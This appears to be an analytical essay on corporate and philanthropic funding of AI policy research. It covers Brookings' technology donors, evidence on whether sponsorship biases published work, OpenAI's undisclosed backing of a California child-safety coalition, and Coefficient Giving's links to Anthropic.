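The largest technology companies mostly give to Brookings without restrictions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is followed by a disclosure in which Brookings describes Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as "general, unrestricted donors". The gap in the rules therefore matters more for foundations, which often pay for named projects. Companies can still choose institutes whose subjects suit them. An Amazon spokesperson told Fast Company that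 Amazon worked with organisations connected to issues affecting its business, customers and employees.

### How much the technology companies give

For the year to June 2025, Brookings listed contributions of $500,000-$999,999 from Amazon, $250,000-$499,999 from Meta and $100,000-$249,999 from Microsoft. Together they gave between $0.85 million and $1.75 million.

| Compared with | Amount | The three companies' share |
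|---|---|---|
| Total operating revenue | $105.9 million | 0.8-1.7% |
| All contributions, grants and contracts | $78.2 million | 1.1-2.2% |
| Contributions without donor restrictions | $25.5 million | 3.3-6.9% |
| Spending by the Governance Studies programme | $14.1 million | 6.0-12.4% |

These shares are approximate. The donor bands include contracts and in-kind gifts as well as cash, so part of a company's total could be free software, for example.

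The figure for Governance Studies, which includes the Center for Technology Innovation, is an extreme case that assumes the programme received all the money. This is possible even if the money was "unrestricted", because unrestricted money can still end up with one part of Brookings. Under the conflict policy, for example, a speaking fee that a scholar passes on to Brookings becomes unrestricted funding that the relevant vice-president may control. Brookings does not say whether it handles corporate gifts this way.

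A gift that is small relative to Brookings' revenue can be a large share of one research centre's budget. Suppose a centre spends $2 million a year and gets $500,000 of it from one company. That is less than 0.5% of Brookings' revenue but a quarter of the centre's budget. If the company stopped giving, Brookings' president would hardly notice, but the centre's director might have to let two or three researchers go. The director is also more closely involved in the centre's papers than the president is.

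Brookings as a whole can risk offending a donor. In 2023 gifts and grants supplied more than 80% of its revenue, according to its *Donor FAQs* (2023). In the year to June 2025 contributions, grants and contracts supplied 74%, and $23 million came from investments worth $486 million. Losing all three companies' donations would have turned that year's operating surplus of $0.7 million into a deficit of at most about $1 million, which the investments could easily have covered. A young institute that still has to raise the money for next year's salaries is much more vulnerable to losing a donor.

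OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear in the full-year list. Among companies that make chips or business software, Qualcomm gave $100,000-$249,999, and Salesforce and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company each gave $50,000-$99,999.

Google soon joined the donors. Between July and December 2025, Brookings received $500,000-$999,999 from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and the same range from Amazon. The two gifts totaled between $1 million and $2 million in half a year, possibly more than Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together gave in the whole previous year. Companies may make their annual gift early in the financial year, so doubling the figure to estimate a full year's giving would be wrong. But Amazon's gift was already in the same range as its total for the previous year, and technology companies were probably becoming more important to Brookings.

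### Who pays for the AI initiative

Brookings does not publicly identify the funders of its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative. The initiative's page describes its aims and lists seven partner centres but no donors. Brookings's donor list does not match gifts to programmes, and its accounts have no separate line for the initiative. The accounts do include $1.6 million for "institutional initiatives", which may or may not cover this one.

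Any conclusion about Brookings' independence drawn from its donor list alone would be a guess. The list includes the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which also gave to the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, at $500,000-$999,999, and a donor called Fathom at $250,000-$499,999. An organisation of that name campaigns for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would evaluate AI systems, as its *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* explains.

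If this is the same Fathom, Brookings has a sizeable donor with a firm view on a question its scholars write about. Tanner and colleagues reported that participants in a Brookings dialogue generally agreed that independent evaluation was needed beyond government AI safety institutes. That would not mean Fathom paid for the dialogue. Brookings' rule is to credit an event's specific funder, and the disclosure names only the four technology companies. But readers cannot find out what Fathom's money paid for.

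Donors may also have a less formal way to be heard. Brookings's annual report lists a Governance Studies Council of about two dozen people under the heading "Our Donors". It gives their names but not their employers, and does not explain what the council does. Brookings does give the job and company of each member of its International Advisory Council. Doing the same for Governance Studies would show whether any council member works for a company whose products the programme studies.

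### How outsiders find out

Most of what outsiders know about these gifts comes from Brookings itself. It has published a list of donors every year since 1983, and it doesn't let companies, corporate foundations or governments give anonymously. Individuals and other foundations can ask to stay anonymous, although Brookings discourages this and reviews their gifts the same way it reviews others.

Under this exception, 12 donors who each gave Brookings $100,000 or more in the year to June 2025 remained anonymous. Going by the donation bands, these donors gave at least $5.25 million in total, at least three times the most that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can have given. If Brookings followed its own rule, none of the 12 was a company, but readers cannot tell whether any of them was a person who made a fortune from AI shares.

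Brookings also publishes a list of contributions to comply with House Rule XI, clause 2(g), which covers witnesses before House committees. Brookings quotes the rule on federal grants and contracts and on payments from foreign governments, but its list also includes companies and foundations. It updates the list after December and June, so outsiders could learn of Google.org's gift without waiting for the next annual report.

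*Think Tank Transparency* (2021), by the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, explains why testimony deserves particular attention. It points to cases in which experts' reports, articles and evidence to Congress appeared to benefit their funders without any disclosure of the connection. A member of Congress who hears from a Brookings scholar can look up the institution's donors, but the list does not show who paid for the work behind the testimony.

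Tax filings only partly show who funds Brookings. It posts its Form 990, the annual return of a tax-exempt organisation, alongside its audited accounts. The form shows revenue, spending, senior salaries and lobbying. A charity must name its large donors to the tax authority but can remove the names from the public copy. Researchers can still trace money from private foundations, which must list the grants they make in their own filings, but ordinary companies have no such duty.

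People who track think-tank funding therefore rely heavily on the institutes' own vague lists. In 2022 the *Financial Times* added up gifts from Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple to four Washington institutes, including Brookings. The total was between $625,000 and $1.2 million in 2017-18, and between $1.2 million and $2.7 million in 2019-20, according to the Greek newspaper *Proto Thema*. The minimum nearly doubled, but without exact amounts, the actual change could be anything from no growth to a fourfold increase.

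A disclosure beside an article is more useful to most readers than a list on another page, because they see it while reading the article, but it can still be incomplete. Tanner and colleagues mentioned the chief executives of Salesforce and Qualcomm. Both companies gave to Brookings in the year to June 2025, but neither appears in the disclosure. They may have stopped giving by August 2026, or Brookings may leave out smaller donors. The article also mentioned OpenAI and Anthropic, so their absence from the disclosure is weak evidence that neither was a donor by then.

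Among other institutes with AI programmes, CSET groups named donors into bands by amount, as Brookings does, while FAI publishes the share of its income that comes from industry and venture capital. FAI's figure makes its overall dependence on business easy to see. To estimate the same for Brookings, a reader has to classify hundreds of donors and guess how much each gave within its band.

The Quincy Institute's *Transparency and Conflict of Interest* policy is to name everyone who gives $5,000 or more, which is stricter on large donors than Brookings's practice. Brookings names many people who gave less than $250, but under Quincy's policy it would also have to name the anonymous donor who gave at least $2 million.

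## Does corporate funding change what is published?

A donor list shows who paid an institute, but not whether the money changed what it published. Critics of corporate funding believe that it often does. They draw on an older theory about regulators, which the economist George Stigler summed up by saying that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article that quotes Stigler, cautions that this does not make all regulation futile. Rules drift over time towards what concentrated industries prefer, and they drift further where, as in AI, technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

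Stigler's theory concerned the officials who make the rules. The argument about think tanks concerns the people who advise them, and it has four steps:

1. Policy institutes depend on corporate money.
2. Companies give to institutes whose work suits them.
3. Researchers know this and adjust their work to keep the money coming.
4. Published advice therefore leans towards the funders.

### How well each step holds up

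Dependence on corporate money varies too much between organisations for a general claim about its effect on what they publish. Companies provide about half of Partnership on AI's income and nearly a third of FAI's, but none of AI Now's, and Brookings could lose its largest technology donors without much trouble. The argument for such an effect is stronger for a single research centre or a young institute than for think tanks as a whole.

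There is good evidence that companies give strategically. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) studied foundations linked to large US corporations and estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That is about two and a half times what companies gave each year through political action committees, which raise and spend money for political campaigns. The 6.3% is an average that includes gifts to museums and food banks, and a gift to a policy institute is more likely to have a political purpose.

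The claim that researchers adjust their work to suit donors is the hardest to prove, because a study that nobody proposes leaves no evidence. There are also good reasons to doubt that this happens at every institute. Scholars at Brookings have publicly attacked proposals that its donors supported. Researchers care about their reputations among other researchers, and a company gains little from the support of an institute that nobody believes. The critics' best answer is that an institute can be tough on its donors most of the time and still go easy on them on the one or two subjects they care about most.

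Even if published advice does lean towards funders, the money may not be the cause.

### Selection and influence

A company may fund people who already agree with it (selection), or its money may change what people write (influence). Both make funded research more favorable to the funder than other research, so comparing funded research with other research cannot separate selection from influence.

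A company can distort a debate by choosing whom to fund, even if every researcher is honest. Suppose ten institutes of equal size study whether frontier AI developers should need a licence, and five are in favour and five against. A company that dislikes licensing then doubles the budgets of the five opponents, who publish twice as much. Two-thirds of the papers now oppose licensing, although nobody has changed their mind.

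A reader deciding whether to trust a particular paper mainly needs to know whether the funder influenced its conclusions. A congressional committee trying to learn what experts think also needs to know how funders selected which work to support. Giving authors the final say over their conclusions protects against influence but not selection. Addressing selection requires money from other sources or readers who know who pays for what.

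### Lessons from drug trials

Medicine has the best research on sponsorship, because many trials test the same drugs and measure the same outcomes. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by a network that assesses medical evidence, covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked well and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

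The usual measures of trial quality did not explain the gap. Randomisation and patient follow-up were no worse in sponsored studies, and blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment) was better. But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often. This is a warning for policy research, where busy readers often see only the recommendations.

Cochrane's comparison doesn't separate the influence of funding from selection, since companies may mainly sponsor trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. A later study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, has a similar problem. It found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The difference could be because the other funders restrained the company or because they were drawn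 to riskier questions.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same combination of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials that compared it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its own manufacturer was involved.

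Both explanations were partly right. Companies did test more effective drugs and compare them with weaker ones, so simple comparisons exaggerate the effect of sponsorship. But sponsorship still had an effect when the drugs were the same, mostly because trials with results that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, the effect shrank. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, although other medical research practices were changing at the time.

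An institute can leave every author's text alone and still produce a biased body of work by dropping studies that would annoy a donor. This suggests that people who worry about think tanks should pay more attention to papers that are never published. A public register that listed each sponsored policy study before work began would let readers see which ones never came out, and it would cost very little.

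The size of the effect in medicine is a poor guide to its size in AI policy. Trials of antidepressants use standard measures of how patients are doing, while a paper on AI liability rests largely on judgement, so a biased author has more room to slant the conclusions and the bias is harder to detect. But companies may have less reason to influence think-tank papers, because few of them threaten a company's main product, whereas a failed trial can ruin a drug.

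### When a company's grantees write to regulators

Research on US regulation comes closer to the work of think tanks. Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before finalizing the rule. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with grants to non-profits from foundations linked to large companies.

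Bertrand and colleagues found that a non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if it had received money from the company's foundation in the previous year. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other non-profits' comments were. The researchers compared the same company and non-profit at different times, so long-standing agreement between them cannot explain the pattern. The agency's discussion of the final rule was also closer to the company's comment when a non-profit the company had recently funded commented too. This is weaker evidence of distortion, because the agency may have found the argument convincing.

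Non-profits may be selling their opinions, or companies may be finding groups that already agree with them about a coming rule and paying for the staff time those groups need to say so. Bertrand and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation, but they pointed out that it requires companies to target their gifts very precisely, because comments were more alike just after a grant than at other times, even between the same two organisations on a narrow range of issues.

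In an example from public health, the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million, with no strings attached, to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to describe the scientific evidence as "unclear". The example fits influence better than selection because the association's position changed, but a single case cannot show how often this happens.

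The study covers non-profits of all kinds, from research groups to civil rights organisations, and its data end before most AI policy institutes existed. It relies on the tax filings of corporate foundations, so it misses money that companies give directly. Even so, it makes a purely innocent explanation of corporate giving harder to believe.

### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues coded 100 news articles to map corporate influence on AI rules. They recorded 249 instances of capture and sorted them into 27 patterns, including lobbying, the revolving door, paying for research and "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety but does little about it.

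The 27 patterns are categories that the researchers built from earlier studies and ten months of weekly discussions, not 27 separate discoveries about AI companies. The list is useful because it gives investigators things to look for and treats funding research as one method among many. One of the patterns the researchers recorded most often, disregarding existing laws, has little to do with think tanks.

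The researchers drew 25 articles at random from 100 that experts had shared in a private forum, and selected another 75 from Reuters coverage around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 articles in the sample as coming from around these events, but the researchers applied that rule only to the Reuters articles.

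The two sets gave very different results:

| Pattern | Articles from the experts' forum (25) | Reuters articles (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| No capture found | 0 articles | 11 articles |

Lobbying was no less common in the Reuters stories than in the articles the experts shared. The experts had shared articles because they were about capture, while Reuters covered AI policy more broadly. A count of news stories therefore depends heavily on who chose them, and also on what reporters can find out. Reporters cover lawsuits and ministers' new jobs, but almost never a think tank's decision not to study a donor's business.

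The coding took a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same patterns for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and kept only the labels they could agree on. This is a reasonable procedure, but a different pair of readers might have reached a different total.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. Birhane and colleagues treated "regulation stifles innovation" as a narrative used to justify capture. Companies do use it that way, but an official may also say it about a badly drafted rule and be right.

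The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture there is or what it causes, but they want policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which goes further than their data can support. News reports can establish that something happened and show how it was done. Estimating how often it happens would require a full list of institutes or decisions, including those where nothing newsworthy occurred.

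Birhane and colleagues also reviewed research on corporate influence over AI research. Companies control much of the computing power and data, pay academics who keep their university posts, and sponsor major conferences on the harms of algorithms. One such conference, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, accepted their paper, so sponsorship evidently did not keep out a sharp attack on the industry. One can also ask whether their laboratory's funders, which include the MacArthur Foundation and Luminate, chose researchers who already distrusted the companies.

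### Two disputes at think tanks

Individual cases can show how pressure works inside an institute, although the people involved seldom agree on what happened. Barry Lynn ran a team on monopoly power at New America, a Washington think tank. In June 2017 he welcomed the European Union's €2.4 billion antitrust fine on Google. New America's donors included Google and Eric Schmidt, who was then executive chairman of Google's parent company and had previously chaired New America's board.

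That August, The New York Times reported that Schmidt had expressed his displeasure to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, and that she had then told Lynn his team would have to leave. Lynn blamed Google's influence. Slaughter said the problem was Lynn's conduct towards the institution and his colleagues, not the content of his work. Google denied playing any part. The team became a separate organisation, the Open Markets Institute.

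Hiring is the most clearly disputed of the five protections. Lynn had been free to study monopolies at an institute that Google helped to fund, and he published conclusions that Google disliked. According to the Times, he lost his place there as a result, while Slaughter attributed his departure to a quarrel about management. Both accounts could be partly true, since a president may tolerate a difficult colleague until he starts to cost the institute money.

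Whichever account is correct, anyone at New America who was thinking of criticising a large donor had now seen a colleague do so and leave. That could make other researchers more cautious, even if funders said nothing more.

A year earlier, in August 2016, the Times had used internal documents to argue that think tanks, including Brookings, were helping corporate donors advance their business interests. One example was Lennar, a home builder that had given Brookings $400,000 and was redeveloping Hunters Point, a former naval shipyard in San Francisco. The Times reported that Brookings had supported the project while taking the company's money. Brookings denied that donors had compromised its integrity or independence.

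This dispute was mainly about the choice of topic. A scholar can sincerely admire a redevelopment scheme and describe it accurately, but still be writing about it because the developer is a donor. Brookings said that nobody bought its conclusions, which could be true even if donations influenced what it studied. Its current rules forbid staff to promote a donor's interests, but studying a donor's project can be hard to distinguish from promoting it.

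The two cases show that corporate donors can cause trouble at respected institutes, but not how often this happens. It is hard to know whether the cases became famous because they were unusual or because somebody leaked documents.

### A campaign that hid its sponsor

In spring 2026 several child safety groups in California said they had been asked to support a campaign without being told who was behind it. This raises the problem of concealment, which is separate from whether money changes scholars' minds. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition is a political action committee, not a think tank, and had no research findings for a funder to influence, so the case provides no evidence on that question.

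OpenAI's interest in the policy was public. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*, its lobbyists had opposed a 2025 bill on children and AI co-sponsored by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. The two organisations then proposed rival ballot initiatives. On 9 January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that they had merged these into the Parents and Kids Safe AI Act, which would require companies to use age checks to protect children.

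The San Francisco Standard reported in April that OpenAI was also the coalition's only funder, and that invitations to join had left this out. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From* (Zukas, 2026) summarizes the Standard's findings in detail. Three OpenAI lawyers set up the committee in January. In February its emails described the ballot initiative as sponsored by Common Sense, and OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer. By March, when the coalition was asking groups to endorse general principles for a law, that mention was gone, and the coalition's website did not mention OpenAI either.

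Zukas writes for a company that sells virtual private networks, which people can use to get round age checks, so the company has a commercial interest in the issue. But other outlets took the same central facts from the Standard. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI...* also quotes an unnamed non-profit leader who found the emails "pretty misleading". Two of the 14 organisations that the coalition listed at its launch resigned, and a third learned of OpenAI's role from the Standard's reporter.

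Some coverage overstated what OpenAI funded. The headline of Wilkins's article, *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*, suggests that OpenAI was secretly paying for the groups' research. But according to the article itself, OpenAI paid for the coalition, which then asked the groups for endorsements.

OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo before publication. The News International's *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure* quotes OpenAI and coalition members as saying they were "fighting for the strongest child AI safety law in the nation". The statement defends the campaign's aim but does not explain why the emails left out its funder. OpenAI could fairly point out that its support for the ballot measure had been in the news since January. The Standard itself found the coalition's principles vague but fairly uncontroversial,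 and a group might have endorsed them regardless of who funded the coalition.

The funder's identity still mattered to the people asked to endorse the campaign. In March, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and other groups called on OpenAI to withdraw the ballot initiative, partly because they believed it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT. A child safety group would reasonably want to know, before endorsing the campaign, that a defendant in such cases was paying for it.

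None of the five protections deals with the case where a company organises groups to speak on an issue. Even if a group chooses its own topic and writes every word of its statement, a legislator may still mistake it for an independent voice. Bertrand and colleagues similarly argued that hidden funding can mislead regulators even when every comment is sincere. Naming the funder in the first line of the invitation would have solved most of the problem.

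### Company grants in the open

OpenAI was much more open about its grants for policy research. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out the company's own ideas for spreading the benefits of advanced AI and offered fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, along with up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. By June the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing whom to fund.

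If the author names the grant, readers of a paper from this programme can find out who paid and what the company thinks. OpenAI also invited people to challenge its ideas. But the money is for work that "builds on these and related policy ideas", so OpenAI has set the starting point. A researcher who thinks the main problem is the size of companies like OpenAI could apply, but might reasonably expect a proposal on sharing AI's profits to do better.

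The announcement does not cover who controls the conclusions or whether grantees must publish. OpenAI accepted stronger terms for another project that November. Its *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* commits $2 million to an international research network whose charter lets research teams control their conclusions and promises publication of negative or inconclusive findings. That promise is especially valuable, given what Oostrom found about drug trials. OpenAI could attach the same terms to its policy grants at no extra cost.

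Openness does not remove selection. It does let readers allow for it, which the groups in California had no chance to do.

### A study that could separate selection from influence

A grant programme with far more applicants than it can fund would allow a proper test of the capture argument. The company would first shortlist the researchers it would be happy to fund. All applicants, shortlisted or not, would then record their views on a fixed set of policy questions, including some that affect the company's profits, such as who should pay when an AI system causes harm. If the shortlisted researchers were already friendlier to the company than the rejected ones, selection would explain that difference.

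A lottery would then divide the shortlist into three groups. One would get the company's money, another would get the same amount from a funder with no stake in AI, and the last would get nothing. The second group is needed because any grant gives people time to write more and perhaps to think differently. After two or three years, readers who did not know who had funded whom would score each researcher's work on the original questions. A difference in scores between the two funded groups would show the company's influence.

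Researchers would have to register their studies at the start, so that abandoned papers counted too. Those who did not get the company's money might also stay polite in the hope of getting it next time, which would hide some of the effect. The company could deal with this by telling a random half of its grantees that they could never apply again. If the prospect of renewal makes researchers cautious, the half who can't reapply should be more critical.

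The main obstacle is the number of people needed. By the usual statistical standards, a study with about 100 researchers in each group could detect a fairly large difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Oostrom found an effect of 0.17 standard deviations in drug trials. Detecting an effect that small would take about 550 researchers in each group, probably more than any AI policy programme could recruit.

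A cheaper study could follow existing institutes when a corporate donor arrives or leaves for reasons unrelated to their research, such as a company-wide budget cut. Researchers would compare each institute's publications before and after the change with those of similar institutes whose funding had not changed. They would need the date and exact amount of every large gift. Donor lists like Brookings' annual list, which give only a year and a broad range for the amount, are not precise enough.

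## Safety philanthropy and its ties to AI companies

Institutes that want to study frontier AI without depending on AI companies usually turn to foundations for funding. The most important foundation in this field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. AI is only part of its work, and about half of the $2 billion it expects to give in 2026 is for global health charities, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

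Coefficient has no AI products of its own to protect, but its main donors were early investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, one of Coefficient's founders, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its co-founders. Critics suspect that a network which claims to check all the AI companies is helping Anthropic.

### Grants to policy institutes

Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Its tax returns show where much of the money goes. In the year to June 2023 it gave $17.89 million to Georgetown University for CSET, $11.84 million to the Horizon Institute for Public Service and $10.5 million to RAND. CSET's grant was the largest of 262, and the three grants made up about 13% of the foundation's giving. These figures come from GrantExec's *Good Ventures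 Foundation*, which lists them under 2024, but its total assets figure matches the 2023 return in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*.

The grants to Horizon and RAND were for general support, which protects a recipient better than a grant for a named study. But CSET's managers still have good reason to consider whether Coefficient, their largest donor, will renew its support.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that government moves too slowly to build safeguards for AI, and that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. He also defended philanthropic support for "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument but might never win over most voters. This defence is reasonable for spending on neglected diseases or animal welfare, but less convincing for policy research, because the resulting rules bind everyone, including the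 majority who were not persuaded.

### The critics' case

Conservative critics describe a closed circle. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, describes a "reinforcing system" in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, and philanthropists subsidise the journalists who cover them. The group argues that the resulting fear strengthens the case for giving the evaluators more power. It adds that investors in AI laboratories also support the institutions that assess those laboratories.

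Politico had made a narrower version of this argument in 2023. That October, it reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to The New American's *Big money AI tech network has tentacles throughout Washington*. In December, it reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, in a year when Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million. RAND confirmed that its staff had taken part and said that it existed to share its expertise with policymakers.

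As the RAND case shows, donors can pay for expertise that then reaches the text of a policy, though this is not evidence that Open Philanthropy wrote any of the text. RAND had studied national security for the government for 75 years, and the White House could have asked for its help even without the grants. The grants did allow RAND to do more work on the risks that most worried Open Philanthropy.

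In September 2026 the Washington Examiner extended the argument to the press. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. The Examiner had already criticised the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalists to cover AI in newsrooms, in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. That article includes a reply from Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, who said the centre "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" and that its fellows and their newsrooms had complete autonomy. It also notes that NBC told its readers about one of Tarbell's donors.

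The criticism also has a political context. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that Anthropic was encouraging state rules that would hurt start-ups. A week after the Examiner's investigation, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by the president's allies to make Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the face of AI "doomerism". Critics with a political motive can still be right about who funds whom, but their funding totals need checking.

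One such total comes from Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, which accuses Moskovitz and other donors of building "captive think tanks". The New York Post's summary put the network's spending at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion publicly pledged. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes that summary and calls it deceptive. An estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives the same $37.8 billion as the amount Anthropic's seven co-founders had promised to charity. So most of the "machine" is probably money that nobody had yet given, and that the founders had not reserved for AI policy. The Post's figure for candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations was $611 million, about a tenth of the money already spent.

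### How much of Anthropic the donors own

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and sat in on its board meetings without a vote. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares into a non-profit so that they would not profit personally from selling them, their spokesman told The New York Times. He declined to name the non-profit. The Times valued the stake at billions of dollars. Jacobine (2026) reproduces much of the Times report in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

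By transferring the shares to a charity, the couple gave up the chance to get richer from Anthropic, but the charity will have more to give away if it keeps the shares and the company does well. Outsiders cannot tell how many shares the charity has sold, if any. Good Ventures' tax return for the year to June 2024 is too early to show this. If the recipient is a private foundation, its later returns will have to list its investments, but some other kinds of non-profit can keep theirs private.

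A stake worth billions could still be a small part of Anthropic. The company's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so 0.2% of it was worth $3 billion. Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4% after the offering, according to prospectus figures in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Each holding was worth about $200 billion or more, and both companies also give to Brookings. Anyone who distrusts research because its funder owns Anthropic shares has at least as much reason to ask about Amazon and Google as about Moskovitz.

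Other foundations also own Anthropic shares. According to *AI Claims Political Neutrality* (Lucas, 2026), the Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought about 50,000, and the Ford Foundation bought $5 million worth. Luminate, which belongs to the same group of charities as the Omidyar Network, helps fund the laboratory behind Birhane and colleagues' attack on corporate capture, so a funder's indirect link to Anthropic shares evidently doesn't determine what its grantees write.

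### Whether a shared funder means a shared line

Critics mostly cite grants, past jobs and joint projects, rather than evidence that anyone gave instructions. But a donor, like a company, can change a debate just by choosing whom to support. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good per dollar, makes this argument about Anthropic's staff. It argues that employees who share friends, information and a financial interest will tend to favour the same charities, and that "nobody needs to make a phone call".

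The essay also includes the best objection to its own argument, which is that Anthropic employs thousands of people who disagree with one another, and some may well fund the company's critics. Its author answers that the mechanism needs only enough agreement to shift the overall pattern of funding. Nobody could test that claim until the employees had started giving on a large scale.

Coefficient's grantees so far don't all think alike. Lucas reported that FAI, which has centre-right roots, had received $976,000 from Coefficient in two grants, alongside more than $300,000 a year from each of two conservative foundations, Bradley and Sarah Scaife. FAI's president, Zach Graves, said that no funder provided more than 10% of its revenue and that its work shaped funders' thinking, "not the other way around". Graves has an interest in saying this, but the 10% limit makes it believable. CSET would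 find it much harder than FAI to replace Coefficient's funding.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt frontier development, accuses Coefficient of the opposite bias. She has said publicly that it refuses to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", as Transformer reported. Coefficient might think that her campaign would fail. Still, the refusal she describes is what one would expect if the critics were right about Anthropic, since Coefficient would then fund research that helps a company manage risk while it keeps building, but not campaigns to stop the building.

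Transformer depends on this network, since Coefficient is its main funder and Tarbell publishes it. It disclosed its funding and still printed Elmore's accusation, along with a warning about groupthink among the people who monitor Anthropic, many of whom share the outlook of the company's employees. This is decent evidence that Coefficient tolerates criticism of itself.

People close to the network have also publicly criticized Anthropic. Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. After those remarks, a grantee who attacked Anthropic's pace would hardly expect to lose Moskovitz's support. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that had helped create it.

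*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that days earlier, Nobel and Turing prize winners had signed a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, was probably involved, since the article carries its logo. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the centre may have had little to lose after Coefficient's predecessor made what was reportedly a final "exit grant" to it in 2023. The signatories also didn't all share the safety movement's reasons, since one of them, Beff Jezos, is a well-known advocate of faster AI development.

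A better test would compare how often the institutes that still depend on Coefficient disagree with Anthropic and how often they disagree with OpenAI or Google. For example, Anthropic might support a bill requiring audits of large models, while CSET or RAND researchers conclude that the audits would do little good. If the institutes disagreed with each company about equally often, the suspicion of favouritism would be hard to sustain. Counting the disagreements would take a few months of reading, far less time than tracing donors' private opinions.

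### If Anthropic's shares fell

Most of the institutes' existing money comes from sources other than Anthropic. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta, and Good Ventures had $7.94 billion in assets in June 2024. It spent about $377 million on charitable work that year, a rate it could have sustained for about 21 years without new money or investment gains. Coefficient now gives much more each year, but a collapse in Anthropic's valuation alone would not force CSET to close.

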